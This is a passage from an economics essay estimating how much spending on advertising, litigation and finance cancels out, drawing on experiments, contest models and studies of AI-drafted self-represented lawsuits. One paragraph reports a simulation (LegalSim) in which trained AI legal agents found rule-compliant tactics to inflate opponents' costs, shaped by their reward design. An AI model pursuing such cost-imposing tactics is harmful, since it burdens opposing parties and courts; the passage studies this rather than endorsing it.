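Rivals also gain less than their clicks suggest. Between 20 and 47 per cent of the people who clicked on a rival's advertisement returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who clicked on the brand they had searched for. In their 2018 draft, Simonov and Hill attributed about a third of these quick returns to the kind of people who click on rivals' links. They thought the rest might reflect confusion, although some people may have been comparing offers on purpose. More relevant rivals got more clicks and fewer quick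 returns, so some of this advertising probably told people about products they wanted to consider.

A second experiment measured customers instead of clicks. In *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors*, Horton and Golden (2017) studied two online service marketplaces, each of which spent about $10 million a year on search advertising. From 11 March 2014, one stopped all its Google advertisements for 28 days in a random half of the 210 American advertising regions. The two firms later merged, so Horton and Golden could see both firms' records.

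In the regions without advertisements, the first firm gained 23 per cent fewer new customers. Its rival gained just under 1 per cent more, and at most 6 per cent more with 95 per cent confidence. The two firms had almost equal shares of visits to sites like theirs. If they also signed up similar numbers of customers, the rival picked up about 4 per cent of the customers the first firm lost, and at most 26 per cent with the same confidence. For the most part, the firms were not in a prisoner's dilemma, though both had thought they were.

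However, the missing customers were not necessarily new to the market. In a single month the first firm's advertisements appeared beside those of nearly 10,000 other sites, and some customers may have gone to one of those sites or hired someone locally. The result shows that little business moved between the two closest competitors, but it doesn't show that advertising enlarged the market.

Advertising on searches for brand names is also a small part of all advertising. It brought in 7 per cent of Google's revenue in 2004, the last year for which Horton and Golden found a public figure. WPP Media (2026) puts search of all kinds at 21.8 per cent of advertising revenue in 2026. If brand names still accounted for 7 per cent of search revenue, they would make up about 1.5 per cent of all advertising revenue. Even if their share of search had tripled, they would make up less than 5 per cent.

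### Restaurants and medicines

An advertisement can also help the advertiser's competitors. *Advertising Spillovers* (2016) reports randomised experiments that Navdeep Sahni ran on a restaurant search site. Seeing an advertisement for one restaurant made people more likely to pursue others that had not advertised, mainly highly rated ones that served the same cuisine. Someone who sees an advertisement for a Thai restaurant may decide they want Thai food and then choose the best-reviewed place. When Sahni showed the advertisements more often, the advertiser gained more and the benefit to others faded.

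Prescription drugs allow a more direct comparison between taking rivals' customers and expanding the market. In *Ask Your Doctor?* (2019), Michael Sinkinson and Amanda Starc studied television advertising for statins, which lower cholesterol. Drug companies advertise more where they expect to sell more, so simply comparing advertising with sales would be misleading. They used election campaigns, which buy up television time in some places and leave less for drug companies. They found that a firm's revenue rose by 0.76 per cent when it advertised 10 per cent more, and fell by 0.55 per cent when its rivals did.

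Under the equal-reduction test, if every firm advertised 10 per cent less, each would lose 0.76 per cent of its revenue from its own cut and regain 0.55 per cent from its rivals' cuts, a net loss of 0.21 per cent. About 72 per cent of the effect of statin advertising therefore cancels out. Most of the gain from advertising came from new patients rather than people already taking a different statin, so the firms were mainly competing over which drug new patients would start on.

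In contrast, Bradley Shapiro found in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (2018) that antidepressant advertising expanded the whole market more than it moved customers between firms. He compared people on either side of the borders between television markets, who are otherwise similar but see different amounts of advertising. Advertising for one antidepressant also increased demand for its rivals. As in the third row of the table, firms advertised less because competitors shared the benefit. Shapiro estimated that they would have advertised significantly more if they had done so jointly.

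The contrast may come from how many potential patients are untreated and how easily they can substitute one drug for another. An advertisement that prompts someone with depression to see a doctor may lead to a prescription for any of several drugs. Some of the new patients may not need treatment, so market growth is not always good. But in a later paper, *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (2022), Shapiro estimated that antidepressant advertising reduced absence from work, and that this reduction was worth far more than the advertisements cost.

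### Advertising that sells very little

A good deal of advertising produces hardly any extra sales. Tom Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested search advertising at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, almost all of the traffic arrived through free links instead. The company then gave up this advertising, which had cost more than $50 million a year. They also switched off eBay's other search advertisements in randomly chosen regions and found only a tiny effect on sales. People who were new to eBay or seldom used it did buy more because of the advertisements, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway.

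This pattern fits the informative view, because the advertisements worked on people who had something to learn. It also suggests that eBay's result does not apply to every firm. Search advertising worked much better for the marketplace in Horton and Golden's experiment, which fewer than 5 per cent of Americans had heard of, than it did for eBay.

Television advertising for familiar products, like eBay's advertising, seems to have little effect on sales. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated its effect for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the brands would have earned more by cutting their advertising slightly, and only about a third made a profit on their television advertising as a whole.

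An advertisement that sells nothing cannot take customers from a rival, so it isn't strictly combative. It still fails the equal-reduction test, because buyers would lose no useful information if every firm cut it. Firms may keep running such ads because their usual measurements are wrong. Horton and Golden calculated that crediting advertising with every sign-up that followed a click would have overstated its effect by more than half. A company that believes such figures will spend too much on advertising even if it has no rivals.

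Brand advertising might also build loyalty over many years, which experiments lasting a month or two would miss. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman allowed for effects that last beyond the week of the broadcast, but they could not tell from their data what would have happened to a famous brand if it had never advertised.

### Lower prices and free media

The strongest evidence that advertising helps buyers comes from places that prohibited it. Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972) compared American states with different rules and estimated that glasses cost at least 25 per cent more where the law restricted advertising. States with such laws may have differed in other ways, such as the political strength of their opticians. Jeffrey Milyo and Joel Waldfogel had a better test in 1996, when the Supreme Court overturned Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices.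 They found that shops cut the prices of the products they advertised but left other prices largely unchanged. Price advertising therefore lowers some prices, though probably by less than Benham estimated.

Advertising also pays for media that people use for free. WPP Media expects advertising that accompanies content, such as television, games and social media, to bring in $720 billion this year, or 55 per cent of advertising revenue. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the value of free services by offering people money to give them up. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month, and some participants had to do so to get the money.

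Advertising funds free media whatever the advertisements contain. Two cola companies whose campaigns cancel out still help pay for programmes, so part of their spending goes to somebody else, as it does when families outbid each other for a house. But viewers give up time to watch the advertisements, and they pay more for cola if the companies pass on the cost. Some of the money also becomes profit for the sellers of advertising instead of funding programmes. AdExchanger suggests that the largest sellers are probably using that profit to develop AI.

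### A range for the combative share

No study measures business stealing for advertising as a whole, so any overall figure is a judgement based on a few markets. The highest well-measured share is 72 per cent, for statins. Patients can often take one statin instead of another, so those who switched probably gained little. Business stealing may account for even more of the effect of soap or cola advertising, because people already know these products and are unlikely to buy much more. By contrast, it accounts for less than half of the effect for antidepressants, and in the two marketplaces the closest rival picked up at most about a quarter of the lost customers. Some customers who switch also find a better or cheaper product.

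A defensible range for the combative share is therefore 25 to 70 per cent. Of the $1.3 trillion spent on advertising worldwide, that is $325 billion to $910 billion a year, or about 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of world GDP. In the United States, where advertising is a larger share of the economy, the equivalent is 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of GDP.

The calculation assumes that the combative share of spending is the same for ineffective advertising as for advertising that works. If half of all spending had no effect on sales and 25 to 70 per cent of the other half were combative, 63 to 85 per cent of the total would fail the equal-reduction test, judged only by buyers' choices. The half is an illustration, since an unprofitable campaign can still affect sales. The labour and equipment that combative advertising wastes must also be worth less than the $325 billion to $910 billion spent on it, because part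 of that money pays for search engines, journalism and television that people would miss.

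## How much legal spending is cancelled by the other side's spending?

A lawsuit over a sum of money mostly decides which party gets it, whereas an advertisement sometimes brings new buyers into a market. Other legal work, such as drawing up a will or registering a company, has no opponent, and some lawsuits benefit people who aren't party to them.

American law firms take in roughly $400 billion a year, between 1 and 1.5 per cent of GDP, and market researchers put the world total near $1 trillion. At large American firms, litigation makes up about a third of lawyers' hours. If that share held for the whole industry, litigation would cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The true figure is probably higher, because small firms that handle injury and divorce cases spend more of their time on disputes, and companies also pay their own legal staff.

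Politicians and businesses usually quote a much larger figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tort Costs in America* (2024) puts the cost of the American tort system, which deals with claims for injury and other civil wrongs, at $529 billion in 2022, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. The consultancy Brattle Group made the estimate for the Institute for Legal Reform, the arm of the Chamber that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. The institute's press release, *New U.S. Chamber Study*, calls the total "lawsuit system costs", but it includes the compensation that injured people receive, which is a transfer.

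According to an earlier edition (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022), 53 cents of each dollar of tort costs went to plaintiffs in 2020, and the rest covered litigation and other expenses. If the same split held in 2022, those expenses came to about $250 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP. That figure overstates the cost of lawsuits because it includes insurers' overheads. Tort costs rose from 1.88 to 2.07 per cent of GDP between 2016 and 2022, according to CLM, an association for people who manage insurance claims, but this doesn't show whether lawyers or injured people received the increase. A newer Brattle study in *Tort Costs in America* (McKnight, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) covers only commercial vehicles.

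### What each side will spend

Each side in a lawsuit can compare the cost of another hour of legal work with the amount at stake multiplied by the resulting increase in its chance of winning. In Tullock's contest model, if each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two evenly matched parties to a $1 million claim spend $250,000 each, and doubling the claim doubles their spending.

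The parties can have different stakes. If the plaintiff has V at stake and the defendant has W, the plaintiff spends V²W/(V + W)² and the defendant spends W²V/(V + W)². Suppose losing would expose the defendant to similar claims worth another $2 million, so that V is $1 million and W is $3 million. The defendant spends about $560,000 and the plaintiff about $190,000. The plaintiff's chance of winning falls from 50 to 25 per cent, although the merits of the claim are the same.

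Strong claims cost less to fight because extra work changes the result less. If the evidence makes each dollar the plaintiff spends as effective as four of the defendant's, each side spends only $160,000 on the $1 million claim, and the plaintiff wins 80 per cent of the time.

Spending also depends on who pays the lawyers. Under the American rule, each party normally pays its own, whoever wins. In England and many other countries, the loser pays part of the winner's fees. Call that part λ, the size of the claim J, the plaintiff's spending x and the defendant's spending y. If the plaintiff's chance of winning is p, its expected gain is

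pJ − x + λ[px − (1 − p)y].

The square brackets contain the fees the plaintiff can expect to recover, minus the fees it can expect to owe. Under the raffle rule, p is x/(x + y), so the brackets simplify to x − y and the expected gain becomes

pJ − (1 − λ)x − λy.

An extra dollar of legal work now costs the plaintiff only 1 − λ dollars on average, because it also raises the chance that the defendant will pay the bill. The same holds for the defendant, so each side spends J/[4(1 − λ)]. The table gives the results for an evenly balanced claim of $1 million.

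| Who pays the winner's lawyers | Each side spends | Total | Plaintiff's expected gain | Defendant's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner (American rule) | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| The loser pays half | $500,000 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| The loser pays two-thirds | $750,000 | $1.5 million | −$250,000 | $1.25 million |

If the loser paid all of both sides' legal costs, neither side would have a reason to stop spending, since extra work would on average cost the side that ordered it nothing.

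Loser-pays also discourages doubtful claims and encourages good ones, but makes any case that goes to trial more expensive. A plaintiff who foresaw the result in the last row of the table would not sue. With the stronger claim, making the loser pay half raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 80 to 87 per cent and its expected gain from $640,000 to about $720,000, while total spending rises from $320,000 to about $390,000.

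The table also shows why most cases settle. Under the American rule, both parties would prefer any settlement between $250,000 and $750,000 to a trial.

Florida applied loser-pays to medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985, which let economists test the theory. In *The English Rule for Allocating Legal Costs* (1990), Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the rule and that defendants spent more on the cases they fought. In a 1995 paper, they found that the remaining plaintiffs won more often and settled for more. Florida's doctors had supported the rule but turned against it, partly because they had to pay the legal costs of plaintiffs who won and could seldom collect their own from plaintiffs who lost.

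### What the evidence shows about cancelling

The nearest thing to a direct test is *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), by Orley Ashenfelter, David Bloom and Gordon Dahl. They studied wage disputes between New Jersey's local governments and their police officers and firefighters, in which an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. A party that hired a lawyer did better if its opponent had none, but when both had lawyers, the results were about the same as when neither did. They found similar patterns in dismissal and child custody cases. Parties choose whether to hire lawyers, and difficult cases may attract them, which could skew the comparison. Still, the two mattress firms would see the same pattern if advertising only took customers from each other.

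Discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, offers more ways to raise an opponent's costs. One party can ask for far more than it needs, and the other can hide the useful pages among thousands of useless ones. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites estimates that discovery accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs when parties use it, and that lawyers produce more than 1,000 pages for each page that appears at trial. It also cites a survey of Fortune 200 companies whose average spending on large cases rose from $66 million a year in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

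These figures describe large companies and come partly from groups that represent defendants. Emery Lee and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed lawyers in ordinary federal cases in 2009. The median cost of a case was about $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants, with discovery making up 20 per cent of the cost for plaintiffs and 27 per cent for defendants. The median stake was between $160,000 and $200,000, so the two sides together spent roughly a fifth of the stake, compared with half in the raffle model. In a follow-up, Lee and Willging estimated that costs rose by only 0.25 per cent when the stakes rose by 1 per cent. At that rate, a claim ten times as large would cost about 1.8 times as much to litigate. Judges and settlements probably end many disputes long before the parties spend as much as they would in the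 model.

Patent cases come closer to the model and sometimes exceed it. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000. James Bessen and Michael Meurer estimated in *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (2014) that firms which own patents but make no products cost the companies they pursued $29 billion in 2011. David Schwartz and Jay Kesan objected that most of this was settlements and licence fees, which are transfers. But some of the harm lies outside the legal bills. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers found in *Patent Trolls* (2019) that companies cut their own research substantially after losing to or settling with such firms.

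### What lawsuits produce besides the transfer

The best reason to tolerate these costs is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, so a lawsuit can protect people other than the plaintiff. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia tested this in a 2004 paper using American states that adopted no-fault car insurance, which limits the right to sue another driver. They estimated that the reduced liability raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent.

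Steven Shavell's *The Fundamental Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997) explains why people may sue too much or too little. Plaintiffs consider their own legal costs but ignore the defendant's and the court's, which leads to too many lawsuits. They also consider the money they hope to win, which is a transfer, rather than the accidents that the threat of a suit prevents. This second difference can lead to too many lawsuits or too few.

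Suppose an accident that nobody could have prevented costs the victim $20,000, and a lawsuit costs each side $5,000. The victim will sue if the chance of winning is good, and the two sides will spend $10,000 without preventing any accidents. Now suppose a faulty product costs each of 1,000 customers $500, and the manufacturer could fix it for $50,000. If a lawsuit costs $2,000, no customer will sue and the manufacturer won't fix the fault, although customers lose $500,000 in total. If the customers could credibly threaten to sue together, the manufacturer would fix the product and might never face a suit.

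The deterrence that lawsuits provide is worth less when something else already makes people careful. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that regulators and the fear of bad publicity already do this for manufacturers of widely sold products, and that the legal costs of product claims are very high compared with what victims receive.

Lawsuits also produce precedents, which tell everyone else what the law requires, and legal work helps courts reach accurate decisions. Accuracy matters for deterrence, because a company gains little from being careful if courts find it liable as often as a careless one. The equal-reduction test can therefore overstate how much legal work is waste. If both sides halved their spending, the odds might stay the same, but the court might miss the document that showed who was at fault. The first few hours of investigation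 matter most for accuracy, and the tenth expert report probably adds little.

There is no direct measure of the share of litigation spending that cancels out. The arbitration results suggest the share is high, but it is below 100 per cent because some spending makes rulings more accurate or produces useful precedent. A reasonable guess is 50 to 80 per cent. Litigation costs between 0.4 and 1 per cent of GDP, so the cancelled part would be 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of GDP. The upper end is less likely because it counts insurers' overheads as lawyers' fees. These estimates leave out contract negotiation, where lawyers also try to outdo one another but may find terms that suit both clients.

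### What AI has changed

Curl and colleagues argue that AI will not by default make legal results cheaper, even if it makes legal work cheaper. Whether clients get a dispute resolved on good terms often depends on how their lawyers' work compares with the other side's. If both sides can produce more motions and briefs, they will need more of them to reach the same settlement, as the contest model also predicts.

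Curl and colleagues' main precedent for this race is digitisation, which made documents easier to search but also created many more of them, though they say the evidence on its effects is limited. Merger agreements have also grown, from an average of 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, but the law professor John Coates regards much of the extra length as a useful response to new risks. Curl and colleagues note that some things limit the race, such as courts' page limits, and they do not expect it in work without an opponent, such as estate planning.

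So far the clearest change is in the number of people who sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented people, not counting prisoners, accounted for about 11 per cent of federal civil cases for nearly two decades. Their share was 11.4 per cent in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in the 2026 count by May. Cases brought by lawyers did not fall, so these suits mostly add to the total.

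The rise is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit, foreclosure and similar cases, where a plaintiff can get started with a well-organised account of the facts. There is hardly any rise in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged 1 of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

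AI may not be the only cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt and missed payments were also rising. Federal agencies brought fewer cases on behalf of consumers in 2025, and AI-detection software can be unreliable, especially on legal text. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a National Center for State Courts official said nobody has shown that AI is bringing cases that would not otherwise have reached court. But debt does not easily explain the timing. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the self-represented share of plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

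The new plaintiffs do not seem to win more. Shah and Levy found that self-represented people still won fewer than 1 per cent of cases that ended within six months, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61 per cent of complaints that showed signs of AI writing and 54 per cent of others filed in the same period. The difference may be due to weaker claims, since people no longer need to spend weeks drafting a complaint or persuade a lawyer to take the case.

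There are early signs of more activity on both sides. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response and order, in the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, the number had risen by 38 per cent for cases with a self-represented party and 23 per cent for the others. They do not interpret this as one side reacting to the other, since both may be using cheaper drafting tools, but they warn that an arms race could follow. Cases are not ending sooner, and only Congress can add federal judges, so the extra filings make everyone else wait longer for a hearing.

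State courts, which hear most American lawsuits, may be changing faster. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection. In debt collection cases, more than 70 per cent of defendants lose because they never respond, according to Curl and colleagues. Help from AI would not be cancelled out there, because most defendants in these cases currently do nothing.

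Making the loser pay the winner's legal fees does not necessarily limit the number of cases people bring. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports a steep rise in self-represented applications to the Federal Court of Australia, where the loser often pays. Many are appeals by people who had already lost in lower courts or tribunals, which often do not make the loser pay. The threat of paying the other side's fees may do little to discourage someone whose chatbot has told them they will win.

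Evidence on AI agents that conduct a case themselves comes only from simulation. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), software agents play plaintiff and defendant before a simulated judge in a simplified court, choosing from 13 moves such as requesting documents or offering to settle. Some agents found sequences of moves that broke no rule but ran up the opponent's costs or used up its time. The agent trained by trial and error won 74 per cent of its games, counting settlements as half a win, but came almost last in a second ranking based on how much pressure the agents put on each other. Its reward for adding to its opponent's burden was also 20 times its penalty for adding to its own, so its use of expensive tactics was partly a result of how it was trained.

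## Has finance become more expensive for the service it delivers?

Zero-sum activity is harder to identify in finance than in a lawsuit, where everyone knows who the opponents are, because the same bank may both arrange mortgages and trade against other banks. Economists have therefore asked the simpler question of what the whole industry charges for the service it provides and whether that price has fallen.

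The service is mainly financial intermediation, which means moving money from people who have it to people who can use it. A saver could lend directly to a stranger who wants to open a shop, but would have to judge whether the shop will succeed, draw up a contract, collect the repayments and do without the money for years. A bank does this work for thousands of borrowers, so no single failure matters much, and its depositors can still withdraw their money at short notice. Fund managers and stock markets do a similar job when savers buy shares and bonds.

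Finance and insurance made up about 3 per cent of American GDP in 1950. According to Greenwood and Scharfstein's (2024) survey of research on the industry, the share rose from 4.8 per cent in 1980 to 7.6 per cent in 2006 and has stayed at about 7 per cent since the financial crisis. At today's GDP, that share is about $2.3 trillion a year, more than four times what sellers of advertising receive.

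### Dividing the industry's income by the assets it looks after

In *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2015) calculates the yearly cost of creating and maintaining a dollar of financial assets by dividing the finance industry's income by the assets it creates or manages. The income is mostly wages and profits, and excludes income from services sold abroad. The assets are the loans, shares, bonds and deposits that the industry creates or manages for households and for firms outside finance. Philippon counts them on the books of the final borrowers and savers, so a mortgage that passes through five institutions counts once.

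Finance costs 1.5 to 2 cents a year per dollar of intermediated assets, and this has changed little in 130 years. Finance's share of GDP was large in the 1920s, small in the 1960s and large again after 1980, but most of these changes match changes in the quantity of assets. Philippon (2016), in *Finance, Productivity, and Distribution*, extended the series to 2015 with revised official data and again found a cost of about 2 cents.

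Bazot (2014), in *Financial Consumption and the Cost of Finance*, applied the method to Europe and wrote the unit cost as

income / (credit + money + market value of shares + 0.1 × public debt).

He counts only a tenth of the public debt because a government bond needs little checking or supervision. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, credit of 150, deposits and other money of 80, shares worth 160 and public debt of 100. The assets come to 150 + 80 + 160 + 10 = 400. If finance earns 8, the unit cost is 2 per cent, so when borrowers pay 6 per cent a year, savers receive about 4. Now suppose that 40 years earlier the assets came to twice GDP and finance earned 4 per cent of GDP. The unit cost was 2 per cent then too, so finance has doubled its share of the economy without becoming more expensive for the service it delivers.

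The assets may have become harder to look after, though. Start-ups and households with poor credit records cost more to assess than established companies. Suppose 100 of the 150 in credit now goes to such borrowers, and each unit takes one and a half times the work. Counting that 100 as 150 raises the total to 450 and lowers the unit cost from 2 to 1.8 per cent. Philippon adjusted his series for the mix of borrowers and reached the same general conclusion. Smaller movements are less certain. In an earlier version of the 2015 paper, he concluded that the unit cost had risen over the previous 30 years, but the published estimates are roughly constant.

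### Europe, and the question of banks' own profits

National accounts count the fees that financial firms charge and the margin between loan and deposit rates, but not what banks gain on securities they own. *The purpose of finance*, a report that Bazot wrote for the British insurer Pension Insurance Corporation, gives the example of a bank that borrows at 3 per cent and buys securities that rise in value by 5 per cent. The bank earns 2 per cent, as it would by lending at 5 per cent, but the accounts leave this income out. Bazot added it to banks' earnings.

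Bazot (2014) reported in *Has finance become too expensive?* that, with that correction, the industry's share of GDP in six large European economies rose from 2.3 per cent in 1951 to 8.2 per cent by 2007. In the final version, Bazot (2018) found that the unit cost did not fall over the period, except in France. Europe's unit cost did fall after the 1990s while the American one stayed level, so the increase over the whole period was larger in the United States.

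High interest rates explain much of the rise between 1970 and 1990. Banks pay little or nothing on many deposits, so the gap between lending and deposit rates widens when rates go up. After allowing for this and extending the series to 2015, Bazot estimated that the unit cost stayed close to 1 per cent in Britain, fell from 3 to 2 per cent in France, and rose from 1.5 to almost 2 per cent in Germany and the United States. The British figure is the least certain, because London serves customers around the world and Bazot had to assume how much of British banks' capital income came from domestic business.

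The result also depends partly on whether banks' own trading gains are included. In Bazot's 2014 paper, the German unit cost without these gains rose in the 1970s and returned to its 1960s level in the 1990s, but with them it stayed high. If trading gains are counted as a charge on the rest of the economy, German finance became no cheaper. But some of those gains are a reward for risks the bank took with its owners' money, and on that view the increase was largely temporary. Finance Watch, a campaign group that favours stricter regulation, funded Bazot's early work, but his American series is very similar to Philippon's.

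### Where the growth came from

Greenwood and Scharfstein (2013), in *The Growth of Finance*, traced much of the American financial industry's growth between 1980 and 2007 to fees for managing investments and fees connected with household credit, particularly mortgages.

Asset managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage. A manager who charges 1 per cent earns $1,000 a year on a portfolio of $100,000. If share prices double, the fee rises to $2,000 for what may be the same work, but the unit cost is still 1 per cent. In 2007 American asset managers took in $342 billion, more than four times as much as in 1997. Fees grew about as fast as assets over that period, and much of the growth in assets came from higher share prices. The price per customer or per hour of work can therefore rise even when the percentage stays constant.

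Household credit rose from 48 per cent of American GDP in 1980 to 99 per cent in 2007, but it is unclear how much the extra lending achieved. Philippon argued that because the supply of land is fixed, more mortgage credit mainly raises its price, and the work of making and packaging the loans is then wasted. Families who borrow to outbid each other for houses near a good school pay the lenders as well as the sellers. He also cited evidence that lending to firms predicts growth in GDP per head across countries, while lending to households does not. But growth is a narrow test of a mortgage, because it misses what a young family gains by moving into a house decades before it could have saved the price.

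### Why cheap computing did not lower the price

Much of the work in finance is keeping records, making calculations and sending messages, and computers have made all of these far cheaper. If the savings had reached customers, the unit cost should have fallen.

Rent-seeking is one possible reason that information technology did not make finance cheaper. In a 2011 draft, Philippon suggested that an increase in trading, whose social value is hard to assess, had cancelled the gains from the technology. Corchón's contest model gives the same result. If the price of computers halves, a trading firm may buy twice as many, because it needs to be faster than other firms.

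Market power would also keep the price up. Philippon thinks rules for existing banks, though sensible in themselves, have discouraged new firms from entering. He also notes that average investment management fees did not fall even though standard funds became cheaper, because firms moved customers into more expensive products. The evidence on regulation is mixed. France's unit cost fell after the government deregulated its financial markets in the mid-1980s, but Germany's barely changed after reforms in the 1990s.

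The measure may miss improvements in service, because it counts a dollar of deposits the same whether its owner queues at a branch or pays by phone. Bazot acknowledges that his estimates do not separately measure payments, safekeeping or risk sharing, but he sees little evidence of unusually large efficiency gains in these services, except in payments. Borrowers who are harder to serve explain some of the cost. Philippon's quality adjustment accounts for them, but it was not large enough to produce a clear fall in cost.

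In *Finance: Function Matters, Not Size* (2013), John Cochrane objected to judging finance by its size. An industry can grow because people want more of what it sells, and richer people have more savings to invest. In his view, an economist who thinks finance is too large has to identify a service that works badly and explain why competition hasn't fixed it.

The growth of finance looks less unusual when compared with that of other skilled services. *The Growth of Finance is Not Remarkable* (Brown, Martinsson and Petersen, 2023) compares it with services that also employ many graduates, such as law, health care and education. Finance's share of all pay in these skilled services fell from about 40 per cent in 1929 to 18 per cent in 2018. In 2018 its average wage was 83 per cent above that of the rest of the economy, compared with 64 per cent for legal services and 88 per cent for professional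 business services.

Finance has grown more slowly than law, but that is weak reassurance if much legal work only offsets other legal work, and Brown and colleagues say their results have no bearing on the best size for finance. Cochrane's objection is stronger against finance's share of GDP than against its unit cost, which already allows for the larger quantity of assets. But a unit cost that has not fallen does not prove waste. Teaching and haircuts have not become cheaper either, because they depend mainly on people's time, and some financial work may be like that.

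### Expertise as a contest

At least one paper answers Cochrane's demand for a specific failure. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (2012), by Vincent Glode, Richard Green and Richard Lowery, models firms that invest in the ability to value securities. In the model, a reputation for expertise helps a firm bargain, because others are less likely to try to underpay it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A security is equally likely to be worth 99 or 101 to the firm that owns it, and is always worth 4 more to the buyer. The buyer doesn't know the value and makes a single offer. An owner without experts doesn't know it either and will accept 100, so the buyer keeps the whole gain of 4. An owner with experts would refuse 100 when the security was worth 101. The buyer's best offer is then 101, which gives the buyer an average gain of 3 and the owner an average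 gain of 1.

Now suppose each firm is the buyer half the time. Before the cost of experts, each gains 2 per trade on average if both employ them or if neither does. If only one does, it gains 2.5 and the other gains 1.5. As long as experts cost less than 0.5 per trade, each firm is better off employing them whatever the other does. Like the mattress firms, both therefore spend the money, even though both would be better off if neither did.

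Expertise can also stop useful trades. If the security is worth either 97 or 103, an offer of 103 would leave the buyer an average gain of only 1. The buyer does better by offering 97, but an expert owner accepts that only half the time, so half of the possible gain from trade is lost. Glode and colleagues argue that markets can break down in this way when prices become volatile.

The model leaves out anything that expertise does for the rest of the economy, such as directing money to better companies. In *The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (2019), Pablo Kurlat estimated how much of the private gain from expertise is also a gain to society. Backing a good company adds to output if nobody else would have funded it, but mostly shifts profit between investors if someone else would have. His estimate uses traders' average profits, the proportion of bad assets among those they trade, and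 how much the trade in good assets grows when more capital arrives.

For venture capital, which funds young companies, he estimated the ratio of social to private value of extra expertise at between 0.64 and 0.83. For junk bond underwriting, or arranging the sale of bonds from companies with weak credit, it was between 0.09 and 0.26. If better analysis earns an underwriter an extra $100, society gains between $9 and $26. Firms keep buying expertise until the last $100 they spend brings in only $100. Society gains less than that in both markets, so firms buy too much expertise. The two estimates differ widely, which is a reason not to apply either to finance as a whole.

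### How much of the income is excess?

The answer depends on what finance would cost if it worked well, which nobody can observe. The table applies several assumptions to an American industry that earns 7 per cent of GDP. It applies Kurlat's ratios only to the securities industry (trading, underwriting and fund management), which earned about 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2007.

| Assumption | Calculation | Excess, as a share of GDP |
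|---|---|---|
| All securities work is like venture capital | 1.7% × (0.17 to 0.36) | 0.3–0.6% |
| All securities work is like junk-bond underwriting | 1.7% × (0.74 to 0.91) | 1.3–1.5% |
| The unit cost should still be 1.5 per cent, Bazot's starting point for the United States | 7% × (2 − 1.5)/2 | 1.8% |
| The industry's share of GDP should still be what it was in 1980 | 7% − 4.8% | 2.2% |
| The unit cost should be at the British level | 7% × (2 − 1)/2 | 3.5% |

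The British comparison is too weak to use, given the doubts about London. Going back to the 1980 share would treat everything customers have bought since as worthless, including mortgages for people who could not get one before. Kurlat's ratios probably overstate the excess within the securities industry, because they apply to the last dollar spent on expertise, and the first analyst a fund hires is surely more useful than the fiftieth. But using them also means assuming there is no excess in banking or insurance.

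A fair range for the excess cost of finance is 0.5 to 2 per cent of GDP, or between 7 and 29 per cent of the industry's income. In the United States that is about $160 billion to $650 billion a year. The lower end assumes that most expertise is productive and that banks charge roughly what their services cost. The upper end assumes that savings from cheaper computing should have outweighed the extra work of lending to riskier borrowers.

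If a fund's customers overpay because they never compare fees, the excess becomes income for its staff and owners. Resources are lost only when people compete for that income, as in Tullock's account of monopoly. Only the contest in expertise clearly fails the equal-reduction test, so a better estimate of the positional part of finance, using Kurlat's ratios, is 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of GDP. That range already includes some of the fees that investors pay in the hope of beating the market, so adding the full cost of active investing would count those fees twice.

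## What do investors lose in total by trying to beat the market?

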